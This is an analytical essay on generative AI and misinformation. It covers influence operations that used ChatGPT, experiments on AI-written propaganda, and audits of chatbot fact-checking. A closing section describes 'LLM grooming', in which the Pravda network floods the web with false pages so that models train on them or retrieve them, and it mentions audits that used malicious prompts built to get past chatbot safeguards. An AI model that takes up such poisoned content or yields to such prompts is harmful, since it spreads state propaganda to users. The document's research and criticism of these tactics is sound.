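### Whether people want more of it

The best-known argument against alarm is based on demand for misinformation. In *Misinformation reloaded?*, Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) identify four worries about generative AI: that it will increase the quantity of misinformation, improve its quality, tailor it to individuals, and mislead honest users by accident. They argue that the first three are overblown.

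They point out that a larger supply of misinformation increases consumption only if misinformation was scarce or people wanted more than they could find. Neither seems true. False stories were already plentiful and free, while good journalism is often behind a paywall. The average internet user still consumed very little misinformation. Most of it was consumed by a small group of very active users, who tend to be strong partisans or to distrust institutions, and who seek it out. Simon and colleagues make a similar point about conspiracy theories, which are easy to find online in every country but more popular in the more corrupt ones. People also have limited attention and time to read, and language models don't give them more time.

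Simon and colleagues concede that a model could make a false article look more professional. But they argue that people who wanted a convincing fake already had tools such as Photoshop, and that most of the public would never see the improved version. Models can also improve reliable news. Simon and colleagues estimate that the boost to misinformation's appeal would have to be 20 to 100 times larger than the boost to reliable news to shift the balance in misinformation's favor.

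That multiple depends on how rare misinformation is. In the imaginary town from earlier, residents see 9,500 true items and 500 false ones a week. If AI makes true news 1% more appealing, people take in 95 more true items. False news would need a 19% boost to add as many false ones. If only 1% of items were false, the boost would have to be 99%. The calculation assumes that honest newsrooms get real help from the same technology, and that one true story makes up for one false one.

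The main difficulty in personalization has always been reaching the right person, not writing the tailored message. Studies of targeted political advertising mostly find small effects that depend on the context. Simon and colleagues set the fourth worry aside because they expected newer models to make fewer mistakes and saw no clear route by which a wrong answer given to an honest user would spread widely. They wrote this before one person in ten was getting news from a chatbot every week.

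The demand argument fits the content farms, since their number can double without anyone reading more. It is weaker for the small group who consume a lot of misinformation, because averages hide them and some campaigns may need to reach only them. Most of the evidence also comes from rich democracies with strong news media, as Simon and colleagues acknowledge, and they don't rule out larger harm elsewhere.

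### How many people see it

AI-generated misleading posts on X drew somewhat more attention than other misleading posts, though they should have had no advantage if attention is the limit. Drolsbach and colleagues found that the AI-generated posts received 40% more views on average than the others. They made up 7.3% of the misleading posts and so received about 10% of the views. After adjusting for topic, tone, attached media, follower count and several other differences, the researchers still found 12% more views, 16% more reposts and 19% more likes.

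The AI-generated posts were also more often about entertainment, and 77% of them rated low on believability, against 62% of the others. A language model produced the ratings, although human coders agreed well with it on samples. People apparently shared many of these posts because they were fun. The sample leaves out any post that nobody corrected. If AI users publish many posts that few people see and nobody corrects, the typical AI-made falsehood reaches fewer people than these averages suggest.

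Much of the evidence on deliberate campaigns comes from the companies whose models they use. OpenAI's first report on them, in May 2024, covered operations based in Russia, China, Iran and Israel. According to Michigan Public (2024), the company found that AI had helped these operations produce more content with fewer errors, but that none had attracted a significant audience of real people.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), published in February, describes several more. It rates three of them on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6 according to how far an operation spreads. Category 3 means that the content reached several communities on several platforms, and Category 4 means that mainstream media published it. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October, adds a Russian and an Iranian operation. CyberScoop's *OpenAI says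 Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (2026) gives their ratings as 4 and 5 and describes them as the first campaigns that OpenAI considered high-impact.

| Operation and likely origin | Main use of ChatGPT | Known audience | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trolling Stone (Pakistan, Armenia, Uruguay and others) | Articles and comments defending an alleged Russian cult leader held in Argentina | A few hundred followers per page, but some articles in regional news outlets | Low 4 |
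| No Bell (Russia) | Articles and posts on African politics | About 3,000 followers on the largest page, but articles on mainstream African sites | Low 4 |
| Fish Food (Russia) | Posts, comments and translations | Many accounts with tens of thousands of followers | High 3 |
| Campaign against Sanae Takaichi (China) | Editing a progress report | At most 4 views for a video and 108 for a meme | Not rated |
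| Bogus Bylines (Iran) | Editing and pitching articles | Nearly 100 articles in real outlets | 4 |
| Dark Clark (Russia) | Reports to superiors | A front organization with real employees | 5 |

In the Chinese case, ChatGPT's refusal to help made little difference. In October 2025 a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked it to plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's prime minister soon afterwards. Later that month the same user asked it to polish a progress report on the campaign, which had evidently gone ahead without its help. The user described a much larger effort with at least hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and Chinese models running on local machines. So the operators had all the text they needed, but almost nobody saw the posts that OpenAI found. The user reported that platforms removed nearly 200 of the campaign's accounts within days.

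In Fish Food, an operator generated seven short posts from a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on six different X accounts. The most popular received more than 150,000 views on an account with over 600,000 followers, while the least popular received 57 on an account with 827. OpenAI concludes that follower counts probably explain the difference better than the use of AI does. Since AI wrote all six posts, the comparison can't show whether people would have preferred human writing, but it does show that an AI-written post can reach a large audience from an account that already has one.

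The operations with small followings did best when real news outlets published their articles. Many of No Bell's articles appeared under the name of Dr Manuel Godsin, supposedly a graduate of the University of Bergen. OpenAI found 53 articles with that byline and no credible evidence that the man exists. The Iranian operation placed nearly 100 articles under invented bylines, according to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed* (2026). Fluent writing probably did help here, because an editor is likely to reject a clumsy article from an unknown writer. However, the Breakout Scale only records that an outlet published an article and doesn't measure how many people read it.

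The operation with the highest rating, Dark Clark, ran a fake research center in Latin America and relied little on machine-written propaganda. *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (Huo, 2026) reports that the operators used ChatGPT to update their bosses, and *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that they also used it to make fake leaked documents. But much of what the center published was original research by local employees, who apparently did not know they were working for Russians. In most cases OpenAI did not see the operators creating campaign content with its models, according to *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). The operators also boasted that news outlets had picked up their false stories, but they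 were writing to their superiors and had every reason to exaggerate.

This evidence leaves out undetected campaigns and those that run on open-weight models, as CopyCop seems to. Careful operators are also harder to catch, so the exposed campaigns may be less skilled than average. But a false story with a very large audience is hard to hide, even if nobody realizes that a model wrote it. OpenAI also has a commercial interest in finding that its product makes little difference. Others can check its view rates and follower counts, but not its account of what users typed.

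### Small actors, automated accounts and reworded posts

Critics of the demand argument reply that counting readers per article misses how models change the way people produce deception. Ferrara (2026), in *The Generative AI Paradox*, accepts that lies and propaganda are old, but argues that people without specialist skills can now produce convincing material, try thousands of variations, and keep the ones that work. Ferrara supports this with real cases chosen to illustrate different mechanisms, so the cases can't show how common each mechanism is.

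There is some evidence that newcomers are taking part. On X, the accounts behind AI-generated misinformation were younger than those behind other misleading posts (6.9 years against 8.3) and had about a third fewer followers. They still averaged almost 600,000 followers, though a few very large accounts may have raised that average. Trolling Stone is a better example. Its users wrote prompts mainly in Russian and English, and the model produced comments in Argentinian Spanish. One user, in Pakistan, had connections to a business that runs such campaigns for hire. Before language models, this would have required people who could write like Argentinians.

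Automating the accounts that post false news could matter more than automating the text, since running the accounts often costs more. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes ChatGPT users who asked for code to log in automatically and manage interactions across several platforms. Their ChatGPT accounts belonged to one of two clusters, likely from China, covered in OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026). If such code works reliably, it makes the posting accounts cheaper to run. So far the change looks gradual. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI details expanding efforts to disrupt malicious use of AI* (2025) reports that malicious users were mostly adding AI to their existing tools rather than building new operations around it.

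The third advantage, which researchers have tested, is that a language model can reword a message for every account that posts it. Campaigns often post one message from many accounts because people tend to find a claim more believable after seeing it several times. But identical posts look suspicious, and X once announced that it would suppress them.

In *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale*, Dash, Xu and colleagues (2025) took copied posts from two real campaigns, one claiming that the 2020 American election was stolen and the other that a secret elite had planned the COVID-19 pandemic. They had GPT-3.5 Turbo reword the posts, which made the vocabulary 44% more varied but reduced the similarity in meaning by only about 7%. They then showed 1,200 participants copied posts, reworded posts or unrelated control posts.

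Neither the reworded nor the copied posts significantly increased belief. Compared with the control posts, reworded posts raised belief in the exact claim participants had seen by 0.13 points on a six-point scale (95% confidence interval −0.02 to 0.29). Reworded posts also led people to think that more of the public agreed with the broader false story, by 1.7 points on the study's measure (0.2 to 3.2). Copied posts raised that estimate by 1.2 points, which was not significant. The difference between the two versions was not significant either, so the study doesn't show that rewording has a larger effect than copying on this measure.

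People who saw the copied posts were less willing to share one of them than people in the control group were to share one of the posts they saw. The reworded posts did not significantly reduce willingness to share. An exploratory analysis found that belief increased more among Republicans than among Democrats.

These results probably understate how much rewording could help a new rumor. Most participants already disbelieved the two stories, and repetition works best on claims that people are unsure about. The increase in perceived agreement was larger among participants who knew less about the subject. Software for detecting AI text also failed to flag the reworded posts, so the main benefit to a campaign may be that platforms find its posts harder to remove.

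### Whether readers believe it

AI-written propaganda can persuade people about as easily as human-written propaganda. Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024), in *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, started with six real articles from covert campaigns that probably served Iran or Russia. One claimed that Saudi Arabia had promised to help pay for the wall on the US-Mexico border. For each article, they gave GPT-3 a sentence or two stating the main point, along with three unrelated propaganda articles as examples of style, and generated three new articles.

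Researchers surveyed 8,221 American adults in December 2021. Each person read articles on two of six subjects. Their opinions on the other four, given without reading anything, served as the baseline.

| What respondents read | Share who agreed with the article's main claim |
|---|---|
| Nothing on the subject | 24.4% |
| GPT-3 articles, all 18 | 43.5% |
| GPT-3 articles, without two that missed the point | 45.6% |
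| GPT-3 articles from improved prompts | 46.4% |
| Original propaganda | 47.4% |
| Best of three GPT-3 articles per subject, from improved prompts | 52.7% |

Reading a GPT-3 article raised agreement by 19.1 percentage points, and reading the original propaganda raised it by 23. Both effects are large, but the marginal risk is the difference between them. The unedited GPT-3 articles were slightly less persuasive than what propagandists already had. After a person removed the two articles that missed the point, the difference was no longer statistically significant.

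The 52.7% figure warrants more caution because Goldstein and colleagues used the survey results themselves to pick the best article on each subject, so some may have scored highest by luck. A propagandist would have to test the articles on readers first or guess which was best. Ferrara's point about trying many variations depends on how well that testing works in practice.

The size of the audience matters more than these differences between authors. At the measured rates, one more person agrees for about every 5.2 who read an unedited GPT-3 article, compared with every 4.3 who read the original. A GPT-3 article with 20% more readers would therefore win over about as many people. Among the six posts from Fish Food, the largest audience was more than 2,600 times the smallest.

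The 19 points can't be applied to ordinary life, because respondents had agreed to take a survey and read what it showed them, whereas people scrolling through a feed skip most of what they see. Many Americans also had no firm opinion on the subjects, and the survey measured agreement immediately after respondents finished reading. Simon and colleagues cite research on political advertising that finds much smaller effects.

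Both experiments used models that are now very old. Goldstein and colleagues expected newer models to do at least as well as GPT-3, and thought a campaign could be more persuasive if it showed people many articles instead of one. Neither experiment let the model answer readers' objections, unlike the studies in which models talked people out of conspiracy beliefs or into them.

### What happens to trust

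A fake can do damage even if nobody believes it, by making people doubt true things. Ferrara warns of general disbelief, which would help people caught doing something wrong dismiss the evidence as fake. Researchers call this advantage the liar's dividend. Ferrara also expects courts, newsrooms and businesses to spend more on establishing ordinary facts.

Simon and colleagues agree that the tactic exists and cite a 2023 study by Schiff and colleagues as limited evidence that it can work for politicians. But they doubt that it depends on AI. In 2017, well before ChatGPT, Donald Trump reportedly questioned the authenticity of the "Access Hollywood" tape. Whether people accept such a denial probably depends more on their party loyalty and their existing trust in the person making it than on what the technology can do.

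The new technology changes less for text than for video. A politician could always deny a written quotation because anyone could type an invented one, while a recording used to be much harder to dismiss. Still, Full Fact's uncertain verdicts suggest that even professionals will often struggle to quickly refute a person who now claims "AI made that."

In the same imaginary town, residents see 500 false items and 9,500 true ones a week. Suppose that AI accounts for 10% of the false items they see, which was its share of views of the misleading posts on X, and that none of those 50 items would have existed without it. If residents believe 30% of them, AI would add 15 false beliefs a week. If talk of fakes also made residents just 0.16 percentage points less likely to believe true news, they would form about 15 fewer true beliefs a week.

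A fall of 0.16 points would be hard to detect in a survey and even harder to attribute to language models. The fakes may not be the only cause. Simon and colleagues warn that exaggerated alarm about AI can also reduce trust in accurate news.

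## How accurately language models check claims

A chatbot that checks claims helps only if its verdicts are better than the ones people would reach without it. Test results vary a great deal, mainly because testers asked different products different questions. Models in one study matched professional fact-checkers' ratings hardly more often than chance, while models in another corrected false stories about three times out of four.

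### The steps of a machine fact-check

In July 2026 the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard asked six chatbots about false stories. One question was whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers who received medical treatment in France in 2025 had stayed there illegally. According to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, Meta AI attributed the claim to the French magazine Le Point and described the magazine's supposed report. Le Point never ran such a story, but pro-Russian websites and Russian state media had spread a video that imitated the magazine.

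A chatbot with web retrieval has to get through five steps to answer correctly, and each can fail on this claim:

1. Isolate the claim. There are two here, that the soldiers stayed illegally and that Le Point reported it, and a chatbot may check only one. If the user asks why the soldiers stayed, the claim is also easier to miss, because the question takes it for granted.
2. Search. The sites that spread the story have pages about it, while Le Point has little reason to publish a page on a story it never ran. Until somebody writes a correction, a search may return mostly copies.
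3. Weigh the sources. The video carried the name of a real magazine. However many sites repeat it, they amount to one source, and a fake one.
4. Decide. Meta AI noted that it had found no official French or Ukrainian confirmation of more than 20,000 illegal stays. It could have concluded that the story had no support, but it presented it as the magazine's reporting.
5. Explain. The warning about missing confirmation first appeared in the sixth paragraph. A reader who stopped before that would have come away with the false story and a respectable source for it.

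Searching seems to cause the most errors. In February 2026, Mirac Suzgun and James Zou asked six chatbots 2,100 multiple-choice questions about same-day news from six regional BBC services (*Reading Today’s Headlines Through AI*, Stanford Institute for Human-Centered AI, 2026). The best chatbots answered about 95% correctly. Suzgun and Zou then had language models sort the 1,497 wrong answers by cause. In 38.8% of them, the chatbot had found nothing relevant enough, and in another 32.7% it had used a page on the same topic that gave different facts. For example, one question asked what share of the world's merchant sailors are Indian. The BBC's Hindi article gave 7%, but a chatbot found an English-language trade site and answered 10%.

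Chatbots that found the right article almost always gave the right answer. But each question had one known answer in one reliable article, so the test required little judgment about which sources to trust, unlike the Le Point story.

Language models often don't give readers enough evidence to check their answers. According to NPR, researchers at Washington University in St. Louis found that the cited pages didn't support about one in nine factual claims in Google's AI summaries. On X, users can tag the built-in chatbot, Grok, under a post and ask whether the post is true. Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, collected 47,899 such requests from January and February 2026. Grok named a source or gave a link in 30.4% of its answers. Another 59.8% mentioned unspecified reports or searches, and the rest gave a verdict without evidence.

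### Matching professional verdicts

DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, asked 15 models to predict the verdicts of PolitiFact, an American fact-checking site. PolitiFact rates claims on a six-point scale that runs from True down to False and, below that, Pants on Fire. The models were:

- OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, a web-search version of each, and the reasoning models o1 and o3-mini;
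- Google's Gemini 2.0 in four versions (Flash, Flash-Lite, Flash Thinking and Pro);
- Meta's Llama 3.2 in three sizes;
- DeepSeek's V3 and R1.

The researchers scored them by macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1. For each label, F1 combines precision (how often the model is right when it uses the label) with recall (how many of the claims that PolitiFact gave that label the model also finds):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

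Suppose PolitiFact rated 100 claims False, and a model labels 50 claims False, 25 of them correctly. Its precision is 50%, its recall is 25%, and its F1 for that label is 0.33. Macro F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for PolitiFact's six labels, so a rare label counts as much as a common one. A model that picked labels at random would score about 0.17, or one in six.

The standard models scored between about 0.1 and 0.3 when they relied only on what they had learned in training. These scores are low partly because the scoring is strict. A model that answers False when PolitiFact said Pants on Fire gets no more credit than one that answers True. DeVerna and colleagues cite an earlier study in which GPT-3 was right on nearly 70% of PolitiFact claims when it only had to choose between true and false.

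Reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, gained little. Where scores improved, the average gain was 0.06. Web search helped more, but only for OpenAI's models, adding 0.50 to GPT-4o's score and 0.35 to GPT-4o mini's. The Gemini models scored lower with search than without it and almost never gave a link.

DeVerna and colleagues then supplied the evidence themselves, from a database they built of summaries of PolitiFact's articles. For each claim, they gave the models up to nine of the most similar summaries. GPT-4o's score rose to 0.90; Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* gives its earlier score as 0.27. The models improved by 233% on average. DeVerna and colleagues conclude that the models can reason well enough and mainly lack access to the right information.

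The experiment supports that conclusion only for claims that somebody has already checked. Each summary included PolitiFact's verdict, and when the models received six summaries, the one for the claim being checked was among them 98% of the time. A model could score well by finding that summary and copying its verdict. Doing so is useful when an old rumor comes back, but it is much easier than judging a new one. Web search gave the models a similar shortcut, since GPT-4o linked to PolitiFact's article on the claim in 46% of its answers. The researchers didn't test breaking news, where no such article exists, and warn that models may do worse there.

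All 15 models date from March 2025 or earlier, so their scores are a poor guide to today's chatbots. Newer models may still depend on earlier human work, because even with better search they can't find a fact-check that nobody has written.

### What users of X ask, and how well the bots answer

People on X can ask chatbots about any claim, not only the ones PolitiFact chooses to rate. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, counted 1,671,841 English-language fact-check requests to Grok and Perplexity, an AI search service that also ran a bot on X, between February and September 2025. The requests made up 7.6% of all interactions with the two bots and mostly concerned politics, economics and current events. "Is this true?" was the most common message people sent to Grok in its first six months on the platform, according to Indicator, a news site.

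Renault and colleagues compared the Grok and Perplexity bots with human fact-checkers on a sample of 100 posts. Grok's ratings agreed with the fact-checkers' 54.5% of the time, and Perplexity's did 57.7% of the time. The fact-checkers agreed with one another slightly more often, 64.0% of the time, and the difference was statistically significant.

The 45.5% figure isn't Grok's error rate, because the humans disagreed among themselves on some posts, and no answer could have matched them all. Many disagreements were also a matter of degree. Grok and Perplexity gave the same rating to 52.6% of the posts that both had rated, and one called a post true while the other called it false only 13.6% of the time.

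Wack and Warren quote newer figures from a September 2026 revision of the study, which counts 1,555,275 requests and compares ratings on 188 posts. In the revision, Grok 3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, while fact-checkers agreed with each other 59.3% of the time. The gap has shrunk from 9.5 points to 1.4, and more than half of that change comes from lower agreement among the fact-checkers.

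Experts in other studies also disagree a lot. In *NewsBench* (2026), a test of AI news reporting, specialists verified individual claims. Their agreement was 0.39 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. An AI judge reached a macro F1 of 0.69 against the experts' settled labels and tended to reject claims that the experts had accepted. But fact-checkers reviewed more than 200 of those rejections and found that the AI was right or had raised a real ambiguity in 60% of them. In one case, the experts had accepted a claim that all restrictions on Iran's missile program had expired, when some remained. A low score against human verdicts can therefore reflect human mistakes as well as the model's.

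### False stories in current circulation

The NPR and NewsGuard test used 15 false narratives that Russia, China, Iran or actors aligned with them had spread since December 2025. For each narrative, the researchers wrote a neutral question, like "did this happen?", and one that assumed the story was true, like "why did this happen?" NewsGuard put all 30 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude, each with web access, for a total of 180 answers.

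NPR judged each answer on three points:

- whether it opened with an accurate yes or no, or, for a leading question, challenged the premise;
- whether it accurately analyzed the premise or the sources at any point;
- whether it reached the right conclusion.

Answers that passed on all three counted as debunks, those that failed on all three as complete failures, and the rest as muddled. On average, the chatbots debunked the story about three-quarters of the time. All six corrected the question when asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled.

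NPR also ran the questions through Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and the Russian search engine Yandex. A page of search results failed if its only relevant links repeated the falsehood uncritically. The search engines failed by this standard more often than the chatbots failed completely. Both standards are lenient, since a page of results passes if it has one good link, even if the reader never clicks it, and a chatbot's answer isn't a complete failure if it has one good paragraph.

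The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse than the chatbots. Overall, they debunked the stories in most cases, but they failed completely more often than ordinary search results did. Google's summaries corrected most of the falsehoods, Bing's failed to correct most of them, and DuckDuckGo's fell in between. This matters because people see the summaries without choosing to consult a chatbot, and Google's appeared for all but three of the questions.

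Google said its products had done well but disagreed with the method. It argued that many "failed" answers offered useful context and links, and that such questions are rare and unrepresentative of normal use. The first point is fair for some muddled answers, but Meta AI's answer about Le Point also contained useful context, far below the falsehood. A test of rare questions can't measure how often chatbots mislead people in general, but it can show what happens when someone has just seen one of these stories and asks whether it is true.

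A more basic limitation is that every story in the test was false. A chatbot that denied everything would have scored 100%.

### Claims nobody has corrected yet

Full Fact got less encouraging results. In February 2026 it began asking ChatGPT, Grok and several Gemini models neutral questions about claims it was checking, just before it published its own articles on them. Over five months it recorded 39 major errors, but it doesn't report how many questions it asked, so the error rate is unknown. Of the 39 errors, 32 concerned a picture or video, such as a fake image of a broken window on a Ryanair plane.

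Only seven errors were about written claims or documents. In one, Grok wrongly denied that the party Reform UK had said it would keep free prescriptions in Wales. In another, a Gemini model attributed statements about flag displays to York's council, which had never published them.

Full Fact repeated its questions after publishing, and some answers improved because the chatbots had found its articles. All the models that had been wrong about the Ryanair picture now got it right, but two Gemini models still called a fake image of Earth real. Grok withdrew a false quotation attributed to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, but then claimed that he wasn't the mayor.

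Grok's answers during the first days of the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025 show a similar difference between video and text. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* examines 312 replies about one AI-generated video of a wrecked airport. Before a community note appeared under the video, 31% of the replies said it showed damage in Tel Aviv, and Grok sometimes contradicted itself within the same minute. Grok was consistent about a written rumor that an Iranian general was an Israeli agent, answering in more than 170 replies that it couldn't verify the story.

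### When chatbots stopped declining to answer

NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports the most pessimistic headline result. The ten leading chatbots it audited repeated false claims 35% of the time in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier, while the share of questions they declined to answer fell from 31% to zero.

Chatbots used to avoid many questions about current events, either because their training predated the events or because the subject was sensitive. Before Britain's 2024 election, Gemini often declined questions about the vote while ChatGPT usually answered them, according to the Reuters Institute's *How generative AI chatbots responded to questions and fact-checks*. With web search, the chatbots began answering everything. NewsGuard sorts responses into false claims, non-responses and debunks, so the share of debunks is what remains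 after subtracting the other two.

| | August 2024 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated the false claim | 18% | 35% |
| Gave no answer | 31% | 0% |
| Debunked the claim | 51% | 65% |
| False claims as a share of answers given | 26% | 35% |

Between 2024 and 2025, the chatbots' correct answers rose from 51 to 65 per 100 questions and their false answers from 18 to 35, as they stopped declining to answer. Whether users were better off depends on how much harm a false answer does. If declining does neither good nor harm, the 14 extra correct answers outweigh the 17 extra false ones only if a false answer does less than about 0.8 times as much harm as a correct one does good. If the harm and the good are equal, users were slightly worse off in 2025.

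According to Desmarais in *Which AI chatbot spews the most false information?*, NewsGuard used ten false claims and three styles of prompt: a neutral one, a leading one and a malicious one meant to get around the chatbot's safeguards. The malicious prompts, a third of the total, weren't requests for a fact-check. Someone who writes one already wants the falsehood, so a chatbot that supplies it is helping to produce misinformation. The headline rate counts both this failure and the failure to correct an honest user.

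Ten claims are also too few to establish a trend. NewsGuard (2025) found false claims in 28% of responses in June 2025. The rate was 20% in *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) and 35% a month later. That one-month rise was almost as large as the supposed doubling over the whole year. In *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor — January 2026* (2026), the rate was a little over 28%. Scores for individual chatbots are even less reliable. Claude's 10% and Gemini's 17% in August 2025 represent three and five false answers out of 30.

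NewsGuard has a commercial interest in showing that chatbots need better sources, because it sells reliability ratings of news sites that chatbot developers could use to choose them. In the July 2026 test, NPR judged the answers itself but relied on NewsGuard's fact-checks and choice of stories.

### Why the tests disagree

Timing probably explains much of the difference between NPR's results and Full Fact's. Some of NPR's stories had been circulating for months, long enough for reporters to publish corrections that a chatbot could find. Full Fact asked its questions just before it published its own correction, when there was often little else to find.

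Accuracy also depends on the subject. In a separate project, described in *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks, on subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. None repeated the core misinformation on the more sensitive questions. Instead, they made mistakes such as giving an outdated figure as current or applying one UK nation's rules to all four. Official pages and earlier reporting cover these subjects well, but not a video posted an hour ago.

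Chatbots can find a question with a false assumption much harder than a neutral one. In one test, Suzgun and Zou took questions about American and Canadian news and added one small error to each, such as a wrong attribution. Four leading chatbots scored between 88% and 96% on the original questions. On the altered ones, Grok 4 scored 70%, Gemini 3 Pro 55%, Claude 4.5 Sonnet 46% and GPT-5 19%. Gemini 3 Pro flagged 80% of the false assumptions but often still answered wrongly, while Grok 4 flagged 59% and often found the right facts anyway.

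The NPR test also included leading questions, and the chatbots handled at least the one about the monastery without trouble. That question centered on the falsehood, and the attack was a major news event. A wrong detail in an otherwise accurate question is easier to overlook, and ordinary users often misremember details.

Companies often object that testers used the wrong version of a product. Full Fact tested the models through the channel that providers offer to software developers. OpenAI replied that this isn't the usual ChatGPT experience and that supplying links to social media posts instead of the images themselves made a difference. Google said that the Gemini models were out of date and that its website "consistently debunked" the same claims when the company retested them. But Full Fact had published corrections by then, which made Google's retest easier. The developer channel isn't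 always worse. Renault and colleagues found that versions of Grok accessed that way agreed with fact-checkers more often than the bot on X did, and about as often as the fact-checkers agreed with one another.

Most of this evidence is in English, and chatbots check claims less reliably in some other languages. The chatbots in Suzgun and Zou's test averaged 79% on Hindi news and between 89% and 91% on the other five services, mainly because they failed to find the Hindi articles. In *AI Misinformation Monitor*, Sadeghi, Labbe and colleagues (2025) audited ten chatbots in seven languages. More than half of the responses in Russian and Chinese repeated a false claim or gave no answer.

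### Compared with a search engine, or no check

Many people who ask a chatbot would otherwise have used a search engine, and chatbots seem to do at least as well. In NPR's test, complete failures were less common with chatbots than with search results. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025) found that chatbots taught people about politics as effectively as searching for themselves did.

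X offered no other check on most of the posts that people asked Grok about. Wack and Warren looked for community notes on 29,294 of these posts. Contributors had written no note on 84.4% of them, and only 3.3% displayed one. When a note appeared, it typically came 7.3 hours after the first question to Grok, which usually replied within about a minute.

Chatbots also confirm that true stories are true, which professional fact-checkers rarely do. Only 8% of the professional verdicts that Wack and Warren analyzed, from 39 organizations, rated a claim as true, while 51.4% of Grok's clear verdicts on posts were "true". Grok may have been wrong about some of those, but in a sample of its verdicts, a Perplexity model agreed with 84% of the "true" ones and 80% of the "false" ones. Confirmation is useful because participants in the experiments that Acerbi and colleagues drew on believed only about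 60% of true news.

A chatbot's verdict of "false" is less reliable when users check all their news than when they check only posts they already doubt, because a smaller share of the items is false. Suppose a chatbot is right 80% of the time, on true and false items alike. Out of 1,000 doubtful posts, half of them false, it would flag 400 false ones and 100 true ones, so 80% of its warnings would be correct. Out of 1,000 ordinary news items, of which 50 are false (the 5% in Acerbi and colleagues' baseline), it would flag 40 false ones and 190 true ones, so only 17% of its warnings would be correct.

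## How false content online enters the answers of checking tools

During Full Fact's trial of chatbots, a reporter asked whether Prince William had challenged Sadiq Khan, the mayor of London, over the city's priorities. One Gemini model correctly replied that there were no such reports, but falsely added that King Charles had intervened in London's affairs. As evidence, it linked to the sort of fake news articles that Full Fact often debunks.

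The number of people who had read those articles may not matter. The argument from demand relies on people's limited time and interest, but a chatbot's search has no such limits. It can return a page that almost nobody has visited, and the chatbot then repeats the page's claim to someone who only wanted to check a rumor. Cheaper production can therefore make checking worse even if nobody reads the false articles directly.

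### Training and retrieval

A false article can affect an answer through the model's training data or through a web search. Training is slower, because a page has no effect until a developer collects it and trains a model on it. The effect can then last until a newer model replaces that one. Published corrections take just as long to reach a model this way. This route gives an advantage to organizations that publish a great deal for years, such as state broadcasters.

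When a chatbot searches the web, a page can affect its answers as soon as a search engine lists it, and so can a correction. Full Fact lists 33 claims that at least one chatbot got wrong before Full Fact published its own article. It lists only six errors after publication. Five are claims about pictures or videos that a chatbot still got wrong, and the sixth is a new mistake by Grok about New York's mayor. A written correction probably helps less with pictures and videos because the chatbot first has to connect them with the article.

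False content can enter a chatbot's answers through its training data or through web search, and people often confuse the two. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) mentions training data in its headline but quotes a NewsGuard statement about chatbots' "retrieved data". If a chatbot links to a false page, it probably found the page through search, but a falsehood it repeats without a link could have come from either source. The same text can also reach a chatbot both ways. Developers commonly train models on Wikipedia, which has quoted propaganda sites, according to EUvsDisinfo, a European Union project that tracks Russian disinformation.

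### The Pravda network

Those propaganda sites belong to the Pravda network, which republishes material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports that the network has about 150 sites. The network publishes tens of thousands of articles a week, according to *AI and Data Voids* (Sadeghi, 2025), an article by NewsGuard's editor for AI and foreign influence. Few people seem to read the sites, and The Decoder found that one had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day.

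The network published so much for so few readers that researchers suspected its pages were meant for chatbots. They call this tactic "LLM grooming", which means flooding the web with false pages so that models will train on them or find them in searches. The network copies and translates existing articles, so it doesn't depend on language models to write them, but the models can pass their content on to people who never read its pages.

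About a month apart, NewsGuard and a team led by Maxim Alyukov tested whether the tactic works and got very different results. infoDOCKET's *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) describes the design of NewsGuard's audit. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, published in the Harvard Kennedy School's Misinformation Review, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) reported little evidence of grooming.

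| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Date | Published March 2025 | April 22, 2025 |
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 (ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini, Grok) |
| Questions | 15 false claims, each as a neutral, a leading and a malicious prompt | 13 prompts, each entered four times in Manchester and four times in Bern |
| Answers | 450 | 416 |
| Repeated the falsehood | 33% | 5% |
| Cited a Pravda site | 7 of the 10 chatbots did at least once | 8% of answers |

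Alyukov and colleagues criticize NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of prompts, for using malicious prompts designed to get past safeguards, and for counting some answers that had flagged the claim as disinformation. The malicious prompts probably explain part of the gap, but in a later NewsGuard audit on different claims, in July 2026, chatbots still repeated falsehoods in 24% of their answers to ordinary English prompts.

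The results of the Manchester and Bern audit also depend on which claims it tested. Three of its 13 prompts concerned falsehoods that major news outlets had already debunked. Another five came from NewsGuard's report, which had been public for weeks, so a chatbot could have found coverage that didn't exist when NewsGuard ran its test. The audit collected 416 answers by repeating prompts, but most of the repeats added little evidence because three of the four chatbots changed their verdict only 3–4% of the time.

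### Data voids

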